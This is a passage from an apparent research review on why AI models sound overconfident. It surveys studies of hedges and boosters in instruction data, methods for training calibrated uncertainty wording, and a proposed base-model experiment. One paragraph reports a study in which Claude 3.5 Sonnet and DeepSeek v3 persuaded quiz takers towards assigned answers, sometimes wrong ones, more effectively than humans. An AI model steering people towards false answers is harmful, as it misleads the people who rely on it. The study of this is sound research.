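Supervised fine-tuning could also teach models to sound confident. Ulmer and colleagues counted uncertainty phrases in 10,000 examples from each of four instruction datasets: Aya, Tülu 3, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat. Boosters outnumbered hedges in all but Tülu 3. But in every dataset except Aya, most of the phrases were neutral or ambiguous, so reading each one in context could change the result.

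Ulmer and colleagues also found some support for the pretraining explanation. Phrases that were common in collections of news, books, Reddit comments and other text tended to be common in the replies of six commercial assistants, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53. But they don't know whether the assistants trained on those collections, and some phrases are common in almost any English. The correlations also reflect only which phrases a model prefers, so a model could prefer the same phrases as the corpus while hedging much less often.

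When a prompt cast the same assistants as citizens answering a monarch, they almost always expressed some uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Post-training had evidently not removed their ability to hedge.

### Whether the remaining hedges mean anything

If post-training only made hedges rarer, those that remained could still be useful. In the 2023 tests by Zhou and colleagues, answers with a booster were right 53% of the time and answers with a hedge 32%. The boosted answers were badly overconfident, but the wording still helped to rank answers by how likely they were to be right.

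*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tests whether each uncertainty phrase, such as "I think", matches a particular level of internal confidence, even if it isn't the level a human reader would expect. The researchers had 13 post-trained models answer questions from 11 datasets. To measure a model's confidence in a sentence from its answer, they sampled more replies to the same question and calculated the share that didn't contradict the sentence. They then averaged the model's confidence over all its sentences containing "I think" to get the level for that phrase.

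These averages predicted the model's confidence in new sentences to within 8 to 16 percentage points in the same dataset and 12 to 29 points in a different one. Most models ranked their phrases similarly across datasets, but largely because they separated hedged sentences from unhedged ones. Leaving out the unhedged sentences lowered the rank correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A user can learn something from whether such a model hedges, but little from whether it chooses "probably" or "possibly".

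This study can't show whether pretraining or post-training is to blame, because it focused on models that had been through RLHF. A base model might use "probably" more consistently, or it might be just as erratic because it imitates many writers who use the word differently.

Assistants also hedge less, relative to how much they write, than people who have the same reason to sound sure. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek v3 and human participants chatted with people taking a quiz and tried to steer them towards a given answer, which was sometimes wrong. The most persuasive humans earned a bonus. Relative to message length, humans hedged about 40% more often than the models. But the models wrote 3.6 to 4.9 times as much per chat, so they used roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times as many hedges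 as humans in an average chat.

In a study by Liu and colleagues, quiz takers went along with Claude 68% of the time and with humans 60%. Persuaders who used more words like "completely" and "totally" were more persuasive, while hedging made no clear difference. This gives some reason to think that raters might reward emphatic answers, but it doesn't suggest that hedges put people off.

### Hedges in the prompt

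Adding a hedge to a question can change a model's answer. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added one of 50 phrases to the end of trivia questions, such as the hedge "I think it's" or the booster "I'm certain it's", and let the model continue. GPT-3's base model was right 47% of the time after a hedge and 40% after a booster. They attribute the gap to phrases such as "We realize it's", which presuppose that what follows is true.

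To explain this odd result, the researchers searched the part of the Pile that comes from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 436 times per million words in answers and 222 in questions. "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 104 times in answers and 280 in questions, often in remarks like "I'm sure it's a simple error". A model that imitates these forums might therefore associate hedges with people giving answers.

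If Zhou and colleagues are right, an editor who turned the forum answers into plain statements would remove a useful pattern. But they only compared word counts with behaviour and did not train a model on altered text. A model's reaction to "maybe" in a prompt is also different from its learning a claim less firmly because "maybe" came with it in training.

In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, adding "certainly" to a prompt made two instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models less overconfident, as did adding "possibly". Some of the effect may therefore come from adding any adverb to a familiar sentence.

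### Training models to hedge accurately

Post-training can improve a model's expressions of confidence as well as damage them. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Tian and colleagues that RLHF made models' computed probabilities less calibrated but made the confidence they stated in numbers more so. Newer methods train for accurate wording directly. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes one that works roughly as follows:

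1. The model answers each question several times, and the agreement between its answers gives its confidence in a claim.
2. A fixed scale turns the confidence into a phrase, such as "somewhat doubtful" for 30% to 40%.
3. A second model can work the phrase into the answer.
4. The first model trains on the hedged answers.

The method aims to change the wording without changing which answers the model assigns high probability. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that, on one set of questions, a model fine-tuned to hedge gave better estimates of its confidence than standard methods based on stated percentages or on the meaning of sampled answers.

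In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme have a model express doubt by giving less specific answers. If its sampled answers to "What is the largest US city?" are mainly Los Angeles and New York, the model can reply that the city is on the coast. They use questions with known answers to work out how vague the replies must be to reach a chosen accuracy. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model made fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on a hard set of questions. Its replies need not contain any hedges, so counting hedges would not detect their caution.

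Methods that estimate confidence by sampling work only if the answers vary when the model is unsure. Huang and colleagues found that 68% of post-trained models' near-certain errors came back unchanged when they sampled again. A developer who used agreement between samples as the measure of confidence would train the model to state those errors firmly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a way around this, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment, which uses a pretrained model's better calibration to correct the post-trained model's confidence.

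How much post-training can restore depends on the base model. If polishing removed only words that express uncertainty from the pretraining text, post-training could put them back. If it also left the base model worse at distinguishing its likely correct answers from its likely errors, post-training could recover less. Training on questions with known answers could still correct the model's average confidence, but wouldn't by itself teach it which new answers are likely to be wrong. The model's familiarity with the words may also matter, as it seemed to when Kim and colleagues tried to teach maths models to write "wait".

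Zhou and colleagues blame RLHF for overconfident wording, but they also recommend adding podcasts, news transcripts and ordinary conversation to the training data so that models learn a wider range of hedges. This would help only if the transcripts kept the speakers' hedges.

### Comparing base models

Post-training is a much better supported explanation for assistants' confident wording than polished pretraining text. Researchers have compared models before and after post-training, and have reduced the errors models make with near certainty by changing the post-training method. Neither kind of evidence exists yet for the removal of hedges from pretraining text.

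The two explanations overlap because the models that rewrite web pages have usually been through post-training. A base model doesn't reliably follow an instruction to paraphrase. A rewriting model that learned to avoid hedges in post-training may remove them from the pages it rewrites, and the next base model will learn from those pages. Researchers could check this by giving a base model examples of paraphrases, having it and its post-trained version rewrite the same sentences, and comparing how many hedges each drops.

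The experiment already proposed, in which models are pretrained on text with and without its hedges, could also separate the two causes. The table shows possible results before and after post-training, using invented figures for the share of wrong answers each model hedges.

| Cause of confident wording | Base model, original text | Base model, polished text | Assistant, original text | Assistant, polished text |
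|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Polished text only | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Both | 40% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Both, but post-training hides the effect of the text | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Testing only finished assistants couldn't distinguish the first row from the last. The researchers should also count hedges on right answers, since a model that hedges everything would otherwise score well.

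Suitable base models may already exist. Kang and colleagues and Niklaus and colleagues both pretrained models on different shares of rewritten text, and if they kept those models, measuring how often each one hedges would take little work. The rewriting changed format and content as well as hedges, so a difference between the models wouldn't prove that missing hedges caused it. But if models trained on mostly rewritten text hedged their wrong answers as often as the other models did, that would count against the pretraining explanation. Base models tend to copy the tone of their prompt, so each prompt would need the same example answers, some hedged and some plain.
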